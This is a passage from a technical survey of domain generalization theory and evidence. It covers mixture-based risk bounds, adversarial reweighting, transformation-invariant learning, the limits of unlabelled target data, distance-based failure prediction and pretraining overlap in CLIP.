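One possible replacement for random sampling is to assume that the new domain resembles some mixture of the training domains. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, bound the risk on any new domain $Q$ by

$$R_Q(f)\le\sum_{i=1}^N w_iR_{P_i}(f)+L\,W_1\Big(Q,\ \sum_{i=1}^N w_iP_i\Big),$$

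for any nonnegative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with distance. The proof takes two steps. The risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the risks on its parts, and moving probability by an average distance $W_1$ changes the risk by at most $L\,W_1$.

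If $Q$ is exactly a mixture, the distance is zero and the risk is at most the highest training risk. This bound does not require $\mu$. It applies to a new hospital whose patients are a mix of those at the training hospitals and receive the same diagnoses. The distance must include changes in labels as well as features, although the stated assumption limits only how the loss varies with features. Otherwise, a hospital with the same patients but reversed diagnoses would be at distance zero.

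But the distance depends on the new domain, so nobody can measure it during training, as Yeom and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore hold out each training domain in turn and train the model to bring that domain's features close to features of the same class in the other training domains. Their theorem bounds the remaining distance between the held-out domain and the others by the sum of this alignment loss, the spread of features within domains, and the diameter of the feature space. Two distributions can never be further apart than the diameter of their space, so the bound would hold even if the training had achieved nothing, and it cannot explain the good benchmark results they report. The combined bound for a new domain also contains the unknown distance.

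### Reweighting the training domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, consider an adversary who chooses the new domain. If the adversary can choose only mixtures of the training domains, minimizing the worst-case risk is the same as minimizing the highest training risk. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the training risks, so the adversary can always maximize it by putting all the weight on the training domain with the highest risk.

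To model extrapolation, they allow weights as low as $-\alpha$ that still add up to 1, an idea from the paper that introduced risk extrapolation. The adversary's best choice gives

$$(1+N\alpha)\max_iR_{P_i}(f)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^NR_{P_i}(f).$$

This penalizes predictors whose risk differs between training domains. The −90% domain of ColoredMNIST equals 8 times the +80% domain minus 7 times the +90% domain. With general weights $1+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ on these two domains, a predictor that follows colour has risk $0.2+0.1\alpha$, which is 0.9 at $\alpha=7$. A predictor that follows shape always has risk 0.25. A learner that prepares for any $\alpha$ above 0.5 would therefore choose shape.

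However, the training data do not determine which $\alpha$ to use. Most combinations with negative weights give some outcomes a negative probability, so they are not probability distributions. Large weights also magnify sampling error. If the two training risks have equal and independent standard errors, the combination with weights 8 and −7 has a standard error 10.6 times that of either risk alone.

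Since the single-round game reduces to a choice among a few fixed combinations, Rosenfeld and colleagues also study a game with $T$ rounds. In each round the learner chooses a predictor, the adversary chooses the weights, and the learner then observes the loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. The results below are for strongly convex losses.

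| Adversary | Lowest possible regret | How to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures only | Order $\ln T$ | Pool all domains seen so far |
| Negative weights, sequence fixed in advance | Order $\sqrt T$ | Pool with added random noise, but NP-hard to compute |
| Negative weights, reacts to the learner | Order $T$ | No method makes the average regret vanish |

Pooling or a noisy version of it is therefore hard to beat even without a meta-distribution. But these guarantees apply only to average performance over a long sequence in which the learner receives the correct answers after each round. They do not cover how well a program will work for a hospital's patients when the hospital first uses it. They are also relative to the best fixed predictor, which may be poor if the domains conflict.

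### Known transformations

Sometimes we know how new domains can differ. A new camera might rotate or darken images without changing what they show. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, start from one training domain $P$ and a collection $\mathcal T$ of transformations of the input that leave the label unchanged. Their learner minimizes the worst training error over the transformations:

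$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{T\in\mathcal T}\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[f(T(x_j))\ne y_j\big].$$

Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of all combinations "transform with $T$, then apply $f$". With on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, the worst error of $\hat f$ over all transformations is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case error of any predictor in its class. The proof applies an ordinary one-domain bound to the class of combinations. If the bound holds for every combination at once, it also holds for the worst transformation.

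This result needs only one training domain and doesn't require drawing transformations at random. In ColoredMNIST, including the transformation that swaps the two colours would be enough. The swap turns the +90% domain into exactly the −90% domain, so a classifier that follows colour has a worst-case error of 90%, and the learner chooses shape. But somebody has to know that colour can change and shape cannot. Including a transformation that exchanged low and high digits would lead the learner to choose colour.

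Learning can also require a very large number of examples. Montasser and colleagues construct classes with VC dimension 1 for which $d$ is arbitrarily large, and any method that must choose its predictor from the original class then needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. Linear transformations, such as rotating an image, cause no such increase if the predictor begins with an unrestricted linear layer. That layer can absorb the transformation, so the combined class is no larger than the original.

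A richer collection of transformations protects against more changes, but there may be no predictor that does well on all of them. For example, the earlier rule identifies lymphocytes by a CD45 threshold. Shifting all CD45 readings by a constant only moves the threshold, so the VC dimension stays at 1 and the worst error is easy to estimate. But an arbitrarily large shift can push every cell above any finite threshold. The rule would then call every cell a lymphocyte, which is wrong for 80% of cells in a sample with 20% lymphocytes. Never calling anything a lymphocyte would be better. For cases where it is unclear which transformations matter, Montasser and colleagues propose a learning rule that aims for low error on as many of them as possible instead of on all.

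### Stable mechanisms

In the earlier example with $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and $X_2=\beta Y+\eta$, the invariant predictor $X_1$ has a risk of 1 at any hospital where the mechanism that produces the label stays the same. Now suppose that a new hospital reverses the effect of $X_1$, so that $Y=-X_1+\varepsilon$. The prediction error becomes

$$Y-X_1=-2X_1+\varepsilon,$$

and its mean square is $4+1=5$. The risk of the invariant predictor has risen from 1 to 5. At the same hospital, with $\beta=1$, the predictor $\frac12X_1+\frac12X_2$ has a risk of 1.5. It relies partly on the effect $X_2$, which follows the label when the mechanism changes.

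An invariant predictor is safe against only some changes. The training domains can show that a relation is unstable, but they can't show that it will remain stable in future. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) also argues that the usual condition for finding a stable relation, "sufficient and diverse training domains", is impractical and that guarantees that depend on it are weak.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

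The reversed mechanism also illustrates why a test on unlabelled data can miss a changed posterior. Compare two new hospitals:

- At hospital A, $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and $X_2=-Y+\eta$. The mechanism is normal and the laboratory uses the reversed scale.
- At hospital B, $Y=-X_1+\varepsilon$ and $X_2=Y+\eta$. The mechanism is reversed and the laboratory uses the normal scale.

At both hospitals, $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance 3 and their covariance is −1. All the variables are normal, so the unlabelled data have the same distribution. If the training data included hospitals like A, a detector for unfamiliar domains would not flag B. The marginal transfer predictor would use $\frac12X_1-\frac12X_2$ at both hospitals, with a risk of 0.5 at A and 6.5 at B. Müller and colleagues call this kind of error a silent failure.

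With ten labelled patients, the sign of the average of $X_1Y$ correctly identifies which of the two hospitals they came from 99.5% of the time. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) describes a more general result for linear regression: if the posterior changes, near-optimal estimation requires labels from the target domain.

Estimating the accuracy of an existing predictor has the same limitation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that we can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on unlabelled target data only if our assumptions, together with the source distribution and the target inputs, determine the target posterior uniquely. Suppose half of the patients in the training data are ill, and a diagnostic test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. At a new hospital, 36% of patients test positive instead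 of 60%, which is consistent with at least two error rates. If the probability of illness given each test result is unchanged, diagnosing by the test has an error of 17%. If instead the test behaves as before among ill and healthy patients but only 10% of patients are ill, the error is 28%.

### How well distances predict failure

A distance between domains could still be a useful warning in practice, even if it cannot guarantee anything. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested this on about 12,000 image classifiers trained by pooling. They started from a classic bound for domain adaptation, by Ben-David and colleagues:

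$$\text{target error}\ \le\ \text{source error}+\text{divergence}+\lambda.$$

The divergence measures how easily a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that one predictor can achieve on both domains. Divergence had a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with target error, compared with 0.71 for error on held-out source examples. In one version of the bound, leaving out $\lambda$ reduced the correlation from 0.50 to 0.14, but calculating $\lambda$ requires target labels. The average uncertainty of a model's predictions on unlabelled target images had a correlation of 0.73 with target error, higher than any distance.

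The weak result for divergence makes sense, because two domains can be easy to tell apart for reasons that don't affect the label. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points that lie far apart, although the same line correctly separates the classes in both. Similarly, if each hospital's scanner printed its brand on every image, a classifier could easily identify the hospital, but the diagnosis might be no harder.

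Several newer studies found stronger relationships between domain distance and performance. *TabMF* (2026) represents each data set as a point and measures the distance between training and test populations. Across nine tasks with tabular data, the distances from its two versions had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.92 with the published loss of accuracy. *OT on the Map* (2026) measures the optimal transport distance between data from different geographic regions, and larger distances went with larger drops in accuracy on all its data sets. Geographic distance alone predicted these drops much less well. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) found that domain distances predicted relative performance better than other measures of transferability when the task and network stayed the same and only the domain changed.

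These results don't necessarily contradict the older one. Vedantam and colleagues asked which of many models would do best on a given new domain, whereas the newer studies mostly examine which of several domain changes will hurt performance most. The second question may be easier, since some changes are much larger than others. Nine tasks is also a small sample, and *TabMF* does not treat the differences between methods as conclusive.

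In other cases, distance was misleading. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) trained models on one collection of skin-lesion images and measured the distance of new images from the training data. At all 13 model checkpoints, the median distance was smaller for images from a different collection than for test images from the original one. An alarm based on this distance would have treated the new domain as more familiar. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested the hypothesis that detectors of AI-written text do worse on text from language models further from those in training. For all three distances it tried, the correlation had the opposite sign.

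Properties of the trained model are another possible guide. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) compared many such properties on ordinary and corrupted images. Measures of sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises when the network's weights change, were about as informative on corrupted images as on clean ones. Measures of confidence and calibration were more useful on corrupted images than their results on clean ones would suggest. But blurred or noisy images keep their original labels, so the study cannot show whether any of these measures would detect a changed posterior.

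### Domains that pretraining has already covered

Many recent methods start from a model pretrained on images from across the web, which may already include the supposedly unseen domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigated this for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP had seemed remarkably good at recognizing objects in sketches, paintings and other renditions. The researchers trained a classifier to separate renditions from natural images and applied it to 200 million web images of the kind used to train CLIP. At least 7.9% of them, or about 16 million, were renditions.

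They then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images and measured its accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong type.

| Training images | Accuracy, natural images | Accuracy, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

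Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. The three training sets were the same size, so sample size cannot explain the difference. Near-copies of the test images cannot explain all of it either. An earlier study had removed images very similar to those in the test sets, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that about 11 million renditions remained. The model trained only on natural images still classified renditions far better than guessing among hundreds of classes would, so some of what it learned carried over to a new style.

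A pretrained model may have encountered many more domains than its $N$ labelled training domains. Holding out the sketches in PACS tests whether a model can use labels from other styles to classify sketches, but the model may have learned what sketches look like during pretraining. Scans from a hospital that has never published its images are a more convincing test of a new domain. To account for pretraining, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides five DomainBed data sets into images that fit well with what the model learned in pretraining and images that do not, and evaluates methods on each part. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also calls for harder tests, and suggests that data unseen in pretraining may need different fine-tuning methods. It warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between domains could make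 it forget useful features.
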